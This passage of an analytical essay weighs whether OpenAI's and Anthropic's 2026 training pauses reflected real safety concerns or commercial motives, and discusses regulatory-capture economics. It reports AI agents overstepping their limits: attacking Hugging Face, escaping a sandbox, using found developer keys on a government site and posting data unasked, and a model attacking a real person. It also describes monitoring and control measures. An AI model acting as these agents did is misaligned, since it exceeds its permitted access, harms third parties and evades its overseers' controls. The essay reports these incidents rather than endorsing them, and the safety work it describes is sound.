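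OpenAI used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and to remove shared services that an agent might exploit. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful ones, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

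These repairs are some of the best evidence against a hidden cutback, because the extra monitoring they require makes training more expensive long after the pause has ended. A lab that was secretly short of money or chips would have been better off with a safeguard that used less of both. However, the only estimate of the cost is OpenAI's own, and the true figure varies a lot from job to job.

OpenAI's statement that the new security had come at "great cost" is harder to assess. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a frontier lab. The delay to research may have cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure. According to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, Altman said new models would still come out shortly and only releases further off would be delayed.

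### Astra and the Critical threshold

The restrictions on Astra have the clearest basis in an earlier policy. Axios reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI had also tightened its controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching a lower threshold for biology. The framework was written in December 2023, so it could not have been planned around a chip shortage in August 2026.

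OpenAI still had a lot of discretion. It ran the tests, decided what counted as being unable to rule out the Critical level, and later judged the safeguards good enough. An insincere lab could cite a danger as an excuse to stop, then say the danger was under control once it wanted to sell.

Outside testing now supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is dangerous. OpenAI's experts had found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and an operating system, and turn them into working attacks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra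 access at the start. The institute still considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating.

It is harder to say whether Astra was ready when OpenAI released it on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the restrictions. In test results OpenAI published two days before the release, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July incident and added a trap, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But a model might recognise a trap based on such a famous incident, and OpenAI designed and ran both tests itself.

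In addition to refusals, OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking abilities and added monitors that stop suspicious tasks. Four weeks may have been enough for this work because many of the engineers had been building similar safeguards since July. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described commercial pressure as the real test of whether the framework would hold. The quick release raises the suspicion that this pressure ended the pause too early, but that is different from commercial pressure causing the pause.

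### The agents on government websites and the second halt

Condon describes two of the summer incidents on federal websites that OpenAI disclosed just before its second halt. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, a kind of password for software, and used them to get data. All of that data turned out to be public. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, agents found freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

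The two agencies partly confirmed this account. The SEC said that no non-public information had been accessed, and the Department of Education found no sign that its website or databases had been affected. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, made the more serious allegation that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

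These incidents were mild compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman still called the most severe event OpenAI had seen. They would be a weak reason to stop training every new model for four weeks. The sandbox escape on 20 September is a stronger reason. In August, OpenAI had said its new controls should keep a single compromised job from reaching the internet without permission. Less than five weeks later that isolation failed, although the monitors, which were also part of the August repairs, raised the alarm in half the time OpenAI allowed.

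Under the rule OpenAI published in August, staff had to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert. That covered the run in which the escape happened, but OpenAI stopped training and testing all its newest models. There is a reasonable engineering argument for the wider halt, since sandboxes built the same way may have the same gap and inspecting them all takes time. But this was also the halt that overlapped with OpenAI's shortage of chips for customers. Either caution or a need for spare capacity could explain why it was so broad.

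The repairs fit the first explanation better. KSL reported that when training resumed in October, OpenAI had tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training. These changes directly address the escape and would also keep agents in training off government websites. The internet ban also makes some training harder, since models can't practise searching the live internet. But OpenAI never published a standard outsiders could use to judge whether the new safeguards were enough to resume training.

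Outsiders have confirmed much less about this halt than about the first. OpenAI supplied the details of the escape that Reuters and others reported, and the incident involved no other party except a chatbot. The later releases don't help confirm the account either, because GPT-6.1 Terra came out so soon after the restart that nearly all of its training must have happened before the halt or outside it, and GPT-6.2 Astra had at most a few weeks of training under the new restrictions.

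### What Anthropic repaired in August

Anthropic's August pause was the narrowest, since it stopped only hacking tests and the riskier training environments. An outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, had itself reported one of the incidents.

Anthropic installed a system that watches a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, and alerts a person. It also cut most of the connections from its computing clusters to the internet. Axios reported that the teams Anthropic had moved to security work had to meet set criteria before they could return to their old jobs, which suggests that the timing of their return depended on security, at least officially.

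It isn't clear that these repairs fixed the cause. Anthropic blamed "motivated reasoning", meaning that Mythos 5 had kept believing it was in a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. In October the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, and better sandboxes would contain such a model without making it any safer. The institute did find that newer Claude models attacked less.

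Anthropic's pause is also awkward because the company had recently told Axios that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. When it said this, it had already stopped some of its training or was about to. A lab that wanted credit for caution would have announced the pause at once.

### A delay without an incident

The November delay is harder to test because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. Anthropic once had a policy that might have required such a step, a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe. The Next Web reports that the company weakened this pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one lab stops while its rivals continue. Nine months later it postponed a run on its own. Amodei can reconcile the two decisions by pointing out that the delay was short, but the old pledge can't have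 compelled him to postpone the run.

Anthropic had just said, in an amended prospectus on 10 November, that it had met a different threshold in its safety policy, the one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes such a speed-up or expects one. The company said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. METR's assessment of the company's faster progress, published a few days earlier, gives the claim some outside support. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not claim that the threshold required it.

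Anthropic's stated reasons partly fit the delay. It wanted better protection for the model's weights, which exist from the first day of pretraining, so it makes sense to improve security before starting. Alignment is a weaker reason to delay pretraining, because much of that work happens in later stages, which Anthropic could have postponed while pretraining went ahead on schedule. It may have alignment methods that it wants to apply from the start, but it hasn't described them.

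Amodei also listed other steps, which make the safety reason more believable than the delay alone does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security work indefinitely, and was now adding more than 100 employees to that work, including several senior leaders. An ordinary gap in the training schedule would not require this. Reassigning people indefinitely also slows later models, and employees would notice if it hadn't happened.

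Anthropic also held back finished models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" it wanted. It had also limited employees' use of one new model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson treats all this as a single delay to one model, but Anthropic can't have withheld a model it had not begun to train.

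The hold on releases is hard to find in the public record. Rojas lists releases of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Some of these may have been late, or the hold may have applied to a model the public hasn't heard of. Amodei didn't name the models or say how long their releases were delayed.

Of the steps taken, the 14-day wait best fits the danger behind the threshold. If new models help build their successors faster, keeping each one out of that work for a while slows the cycle directly. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. No outsider can have checked the 14-day wait yet, because it applies to models that Anthropic hasn't finished.

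Reports on the essay rely on Amodei alone for their accounts of the delay, the staff moves and the holds. Evaluators already embedded in the company could check these claims. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says they have access like an employee's. If they publish what they find, the November delay, now the hardest of these steps to verify, could become one of the easiest.

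Nolan mentions another possible explanation, based on industry rumours from the weekend before the essay that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Anthropic did not confirm the rumours, and some experts thought the claims were overblown or mistaken. If there was some truth in them, Amodei's account left out a reason, but that reason would have been a danger rather than a commercial problem.

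### Insiders who think the labs are reckless

Employees know more about these decisions than outside critics do. The largest group to speak publicly was the more than 1,100 people who signed the July letter. The letter came out while the labs were still dealing with that month's incidents, and Nolan writes that those incidents prompted it. This is good evidence that people who worked with the models took the danger seriously before the companies published their reasons for pausing.

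The letter is weaker evidence about motives. Most signers probably had no part in deciding whether to stop a particular run, and they risked little by signing because their own executives supported the letter. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses as a success for the letter but asked the labs to act "proactively" next time, before "any absurd loss of control events".

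People who resign give up more than people who only voice concerns. Researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

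The warnings from these two people pose a problem for both sides of the argument about the pauses. Someone who believes the pauses were a cover can quote them to show that the labs put safety second, but Coxon left because the danger seemed too great, which counts against the idea that the labs made it up. The labs' defenders can quote the same warnings as proof that the danger is real, but then they have to explain why an insider didn't trust the company to respond to it.

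Robinson was in charge of safety reports, so he was well placed to notice if OpenAI was inventing safety problems, and his willingness to call its culture broken in public suggests he had little reason to protect it. He reportedly complained that the company was not cautious enough. This counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI's safety reasons were false, although he may not have known how the company was allocating its chips, and former employees may have to keep some things confidential.

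Neither Coxon nor Robinson can say much about the later decisions, because Coxon had left Anthropic before it postponed its run and Robinson had left OpenAI before its second halt ended. Anthropic's later conduct did not satisfy Coxon, who spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the share listing, where more than 100 people called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

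Those who resign are also likely to be among the most worried, while those who stay have salaries and often shares at stake. But some who stay are worried too. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. A company with people like that in senior positions could consider a pause for safety reasons alone, but it still needs to explain why its pauses have been so short.

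### Small steps in a close race

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has tried to calculate how much the November steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is the median result from the group's model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and any discoveries will go into the next run.

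Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, while Lifland's figure implies that about 95% of the delay disappears. They may both be right, because Amodei seems to be talking about when the next model will be ready, and Lifland about when AI will become dangerous. The next model could come out a month late but be better for the extra research, in which case Anthropic would lose a month of sales while dangerous AI would be delayed by only a few days.

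The 14-day wait does better in the same calculations, if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would raise the first delay to about two months and the second to between three and a half and five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports such waiting periods but wants longer ones, and thinks it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

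The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is more critical, had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Even if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, waiting 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

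Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard that Anthropic is trying to set for the industry "woefully inadequate". He is more generous about the company's motives. He thinks it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is compelled by circumstances in ways that are hard to see from outside.

All three question whether the steps were large enough to make AI safe. Their objections are serious, but they are much less useful as evidence of a cover, because a few weeks' delay saves almost no cash and so would do little for a lab that wanted to retrench. The small size of the steps fits best with a company that worries about both the danger and losing its lead, and will act on safety only up to the point where a rival might overtake it.

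The labs reply, reasonably, that even a few weeks' delay hurts them when their competitors are only months ahead or behind. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for about six weeks in total between July and October, while Anthropic was selling competing models. OpenAI kept smaller runs going wherever it thought this was safe and restarted the large ones as soon as it could, so its announcements don't read like those of a company looking for an excuse to do less.

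Anthropic's six-week delay probably hurt it less than it would have a year earlier. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI lost time on reinforcement learning and Anthropic put off pretraining. But a lab can wait without falling behind if its closest rival has just lost several weeks.

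## Who gains if everyone is made to slow down?

A pause at one lab helps its rivals catch up, but a rule that slows every lab may protect whoever is ahead. Critics of the general slowdown that the labs' leaders called for in September therefore only have to show that the leading labs would do better with the rules than without them. They don't need to find a cash shortage or a failed model. Economists have two well-known theories about companies that ask for regulation, both from 1983.

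### How a costly rule can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. If the small firms' costs go up, they sell less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take their customers. Raising rivals' costs is more attractive than selling at a loss to ruin them, because the dominant firm gains at once, even if every rival survives. The paper adds that a compulsory product standard could shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

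Such a rule can raise the leader's profit even if it also raises the leader's costs. Suppose a leading AI company sells 60 units of service at $10 each and spends $7 to provide each one. Small rivals sell another 40 units at the same price. A safety rule then adds $2 to the rivals' cost per unit, so they cut their sales to 30 units and the market price rises to $11.

| Situation | Leader's cost per unit | Price | Leader's profit on 60 units |
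|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $7.00 | $10 | $180 |
| Rule costs the leader $0.50 per unit | $7.50 | $11 | $210 |
| Rule costs the leader $1.50 per unit | $8.50 | $11 | $150 |
| Rule costs the leader $0.50, but a foreign seller outside the rule keeps the price at $10 | $7.50 | $10 | $150 |

The leader gains only if the price rises by more than its own costs do. In the third row, the rule still hurts the rivals more than the leader, yet the leader loses money. In the last row, a foreign competitor takes the customers that the small firms gave up, leaving the leader with a higher cost and the old price. Critics often point out only that big labs can afford safety rules more easily than small ones, which isn't enough to make the rules profitable.

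Salop and Scheffman also list research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs, because weaker firms have to spend heavily to keep up. The richest AI labs have been raising their rivals' costs this way for years, whether or not they meant to. Few competitors could match the $900 billion that Anthropic has promised to pay for computing and other purchases, so a slowdown would take away one of the leaders' best ways to put pressure on rivals.

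Many of the costs of safety rules are fixed, so a company pays about the same however much it sells. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs*, the traditional theory concentrated on costs that rise with sales. A fixed cost gives a surviving competitor little reason to raise its price, but it can drive a small firm out of business or deter a new one from starting. If outside testing cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay about 0.03% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would pay 20%.

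### Bootleggers and Baptists

The other theory explains why self-interested companies so often have sincere allies. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because they could sell illegal liquor while the bars were shut. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. In an earlier government job reviewing costly regulations, he was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get the regulations removed.

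Yandle argues that such alliances do best when they address a real public concern. The bootleggers' support doesn't show that the Baptists were insincere, or that drinking was harmless. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory crude, and it is crudest when one company plays both parts. Anthropic, for example, employs people who fear human extinction and also has shareholders who would like less competition.

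The comparison is also weak because the AI laws that Amodei wants would apply to Anthropic, whereas Sunday closing shut the bars and left the bootleggers free to sell. A closer comparison would be a bar owner who wants every bar to close early, knowing that if only one does, its customers will go next door. The owner may be worried about drunk drivers, or may want an easier life with the same share of the trade.

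### Who would pay for each rule

| Rule | Leading US labs | Smaller US firms | Open-weight developers | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Fees, delay, perhaps a refusal | Little if exempt, a lot if just over the threshold | Hardest to pass, since users can strip out safeguards | Little, except where they sell under the rule |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Nothing if exempt | As for other labs of their size, with fewer secrets to lose | Nothing without an international deal |
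| Chip export controls | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Depends on their country | Fewer and dearer chips |

The cost of testing depends heavily on which models the law covers. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests only for models above a threshold of training compute. Most start-ups would pay nothing. The burden relative to size would be heaviest for a company that had just grown large enough to cross the threshold, which is also the company most likely to challenge the leaders. If the threshold stays fixed while compute gets cheaper, more firms will cross it every year.

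Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and alter. A lab that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests or withdraw a model after release, but an open-weight developer can't recall copies that people already have. An open model could therefore fail a strict misuse test that a private model with identical abilities passes. That would help Anthropic, which sells access to private models, but it would also be the correct result if the danger is real. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few guardrails are left. A lab could support such a test for open weights for either commercial or safety reasons, so its support reveals little about its motive.

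A law requiring embedded evaluators would give Anthropic little financial advantage over its rivals. Anthropic has already accepted such evaluators voluntarily, and in September Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This would raise rivals' costs and leave Anthropic's unchanged, but twenty evaluators at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which any frontier lab could easily afford. The larger burden is that outsiders would see a company's secrets and mistakes, which would be worst for a lab with something to hide.

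Export controls fit the theory much better, because nearly all the harm falls on other companies. Chinese labs get fewer chips, Nvidia loses customers, and American labs may find it easier to buy chips. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls in a paper about what the world might be like in 2028, and also wants to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. The company has a direct commercial interest in both. But it didn't adopt its position on export controls to fit the slowdown. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic already supported stronger controls, while Nvidia and Microsoft did not.

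Export controls also affect whether the other rules could be profitable. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If American rules don't bind them and they have enough chips, they could be the foreign seller in the last row of the first table. Amodei wants to combine pacing with export controls so that an American slowdown doesn't give China the lead. This combination would also protect American labs' profits from Chinese competition.

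### "Without sacrificing commercial advantage"

Amodei's September essay said coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead, wording that helps the critics' case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked for this. The company was preparing to sell shares and was, as Karpf puts it, "beating OpenAI at its own game".

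A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could make a lead more valuable. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, and both then progress at half their former speed. The rival now needs six months to reach Anthropic's current level, so Anthropic can sell the better model for twice as long. Anthropic's next model would also take longer, but customers would have no better alternative in the meantime. If Anthropic alone slowed to half speed, the rival would catch up after six months and then overtake it.

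Someone who trusts Amodei can use the same arithmetic to explain why a worried lab would not slow down much by itself, and why it would ask for rules that remove the penalty for being careful. The phrase is also about "frontier AI developers" in general. They can't all keep an advantage over one another, so Amodei may have meant only that none of them would lose its position, or that together they would stay ahead of labs outside the agreement. He was trying to persuade competitors and a sceptical government, so it would have been odd not to mention that they could afford the plan. The remark shows that he had noticed the commercial benefit, as one would expect of a chief executive, but not that he would have dropped the plan without it.

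### The accusers also have interests

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, has made the accusation longest. He calls it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit. In October 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. VandeHei and Allen report that he objected more specifically to Amodei's November proposals, writing that they would impose fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small custom models used inside companies.

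The point about fixed costs is a good one, but whether it applies depends on the exemptions. A law limited to the largest training runs would not cover most custom models, unless it treated each customised copy of a frontier model as a new one. Sacks's objection about China is harder to combine with the point about fixed costs. In August he argued that an AI regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences, would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same limits. If Chinese labs took the market, Anthropic would not profit from its rivals' higher costs. Both objections could be right if the rules hurt both American start-ups and leading American labs, but then the rules would be a poor way to enrich Anthropic.

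Sacks has interests of his own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mentions that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, which strict rules might hold back. He also co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and has defended the administration's light regulation. He sometimes goes well beyond the evidence. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's later appearance at a protest against the company.

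His most useful contribution may be the challenge he made the day after Amodei's September essay, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down but to stop asking for favours (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks did not want the government to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", or to replace lawsuits over harmful products with an approval process. Government approval could be valuable to a lab, since a jury might be more lenient about a product that regulators had approved. But the June proposal did not list protection from lawsuits among its elements, and both labs had already paused some training that summer without getting a law first. Both slowed down again after Sacks's challenge, OpenAI twelve days later and Anthropic in November, though only by a few weeks.

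Vice President JD Vance, another former venture capitalist, mocked AI companies for "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added on 16 September that none of them had said which future model would be delayed as a result. Anthropic's November delay partly answers that complaint. Vance wasn't neutral, because the administration he served in would have to explain its lack of rules if the warnings proved right.

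Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has the most obvious stake. A slowdown would reduce demand for his chips, and the export controls that Anthropic wants would close one of his markets. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s account of his advice to AI companies, "Run as fast as you can". He also said that new regulations were unnecessary and that companies could simply hold products back until they knew they were safe. That is a reasonable objection to a lab that asks for a law before doing anything, but delaying a release doesn't make training safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before their release. Yandle's theory applies here too, since a company that would lose sales from regulation is on the same side as people who oppose it on principle.

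The investor Michael Burry called the labs' united front "self-serving" and also said that fast competition benefits incumbents. If he is right about competition, slowing down would hurt the labs, and it is hard to see how asking for it is self-serving. Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, recalled that in 2019 Amodei was already calling a model too dangerous to publish. LeCun was mocking him, but the example also counts against the idea that Amodei invented his worries to suit the market of 2026.

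Anthropic's main reply to the charge of capture is that its proposals exempt small firms. In August, Amodei wrote that the company tries hard to design rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. His examples, reported in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, include exemptions based on revenue or training spending. He also said the rules should leave room for open-weight models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar argument the year before, telling critics that thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". This reply is better than a statement about good intentions because outsiders can check it by reading the bills.

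Exempting start-ups doesn't fully settle who gains, because Anthropic's closest competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which would all have to comply. Kahn thinks the argument relies on a false choice between regulation and competition. He notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. Unlike restaurants, AI developers need billions of dollars of chips to start, so their industry would be concentrated even without regulation, and a badly chosen exemption threshold could do more damage there.

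Some critics want strict rules but don't want the labs to write them. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither has to decide whether Amodei is sincere, because even a sincere chief executive may draft a law that happens to suit his company, whose problems he knows best.

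### A mild law in place of a harsh one

EconoTimes suggested in September that a voluntary slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Such a ban would forbid what the leading labs hope to build, so they would have good reason to offer a milder alternative. How much this mattered depends on how likely the ban was to pass.

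A mandatory slowdown doesn't seem to have been likely. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". Trump called the fear of AI a hoax that same week. A lab might worry that some future Congress could pass a ban, but it would hardly have stopped a training run in July to prevent one.

The labs had more to fear from the executive branch, which was already interfering with their releases. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Few published rules governed these decisions. A company in that position might well prefer a law with clear thresholds, even a strict one, to an official who can stop a product without explaining why. That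 preference would be a commercial reason to ask for regulation, unrelated to harming rivals.

The best evidence that voluntary steps took the place of law is the accord the labs signed at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen call it a promise to "self-police", and write that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. A lab that wanted to avoid regulation would have been satisfied with that. Instead, Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Their plan, which is much gentler than a ban, would let labs cross each limit once they had proved their safeguards. They may have hoped to replace Sanders's bill with something they could accept, but by then they were asking for more regulation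 than Washington was offering.

If the September calls were a bid for political favour, they worked badly. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October lawmakers and officials had come to see the AI chiefs as a political liability.

### What the share prices can show

Chipmakers' shares fell more than the wider market on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, which suggests that investors did not expect these companies to gain from a slowdown. On that day, Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.3%, its competitor AMD 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). A fund tracking the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 0.5%, about 2.8 percentage points less than Nvidia.

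In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reports that shares in three companies that buy the chips, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, rose instead. Investors seem to have thought a slowdown would let these companies spend less on data centres. This supports the critics' claim that a general slowdown could save the industry money, at least for companies that haven't already committed to the spending.

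The market reaction fits the theory about shutting out rivals less well. Meta was behind the leading labs and had not joined the September endorsements, so a plan to hold back followers should have hurt it. Its shares rose, although the expected savings may have outweighed any such harm. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at that point, but SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, as 凤凰网 reported. If investors had seen the slowdown as a way to protect OpenAI's lead, SoftBank should have gained. But SoftBank also has large bets on chips and data centres, so its shares are a poor guide to OpenAI's value.

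One day's prices are weak evidence. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk had alarmed people the week before, and investors may have been reacting to those as much as to the essay. Share prices also reflect what investors expect to happen, so Nvidia's fall is better evidence of what Huang stood to lose than of Amodei's motives.

### The letter of 2023

The labs' critics have a precedent for suspecting people who call for a slowdown. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. Elon Musk signed the letter and registered the company that became xAI that same month. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.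 No leading lab announced a pause in response.

Musk stood to gain from the pause he asked for. OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4, while a new lab could have spent those six months hiring staff, buying chips and training models up to the same level. That would have helped a follower at the leader's expense, whereas critics suspect Anthropic of the reverse. Leaders and followers can both find a version of a slowdown that suits them, so a lab's position doesn't show whether its call for one is sincere.

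The episode doesn't prove that Musk was lying. He had been warning about AI for years, and he may have decided to enter the race after failing to stop it. The episode is even weaker evidence against the other signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and had no new lab to protect. They were the Baptists. Musk's support didn't weaken the letter's argument.

The 2023 calls for a pause are a limited guide to 2026. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic was behind then and has since moved ahead. But nobody who called for a pause in 2023 is known to have stopped a training run, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

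Musk's conduct has changed less. He responded to the September essay with "Dario is right", and xAI has announced no slowdown since. His commercial interest is less clear than it was, because his company SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and could lose some of that income if Anthropic slowed down a lot. Unless xAI changes its training plans, his endorsement is no better evidence of concern about safety than his signature was in 2023.

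## What would rivals have to do to slow down together?

Endorsing a slowdown, as three of Amodei's rivals did in September, is much easier than carrying one out. The labs would have to agree on what to limit, when the limit takes effect, who checks compliance, what happens to a lab that cheats, who has to join and how the slowdown ends. A secret slowdown would run into the same problems, so these details also matter to critics who suspect a joint retreat.

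### The parts of an agreement

The labs could limit at least four things, and a lab could find a way around each limit.

| What the labs limit | Why it might work | How a lab could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips are expensive and hard to hide | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
| Capability | It is closest to the danger | The lab learns what a model can do only after training much of it |
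| Release | Anyone can see whether a model is on sale | The lab keeps training the model and using it internally |
| Use of AI to build AI | It slows the feedback that worries Amodei most | From outside, this work looks like ordinary programming |

Pachocki's idea of limits based partly on pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with limits based on capability, because engineers can read the loss during a training run. But labs that measure loss on different text can't compare their figures, so they would first have to agree on a common test.

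The labs also need to agree on what would trigger a pause. A fixed date is simple but unrelated to the danger. A failed safety test is more closely related, but the lab that fails it will probably dispute the test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view from June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

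Every lab close enough to overtake the others would have to take part. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it wanted labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

A penalty for cheating is harder to arrange. If nobody can fine a lab or take it to court, its rivals can punish it only by speeding up again.

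### What people have proposed

The most complete design dates from 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed what they called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
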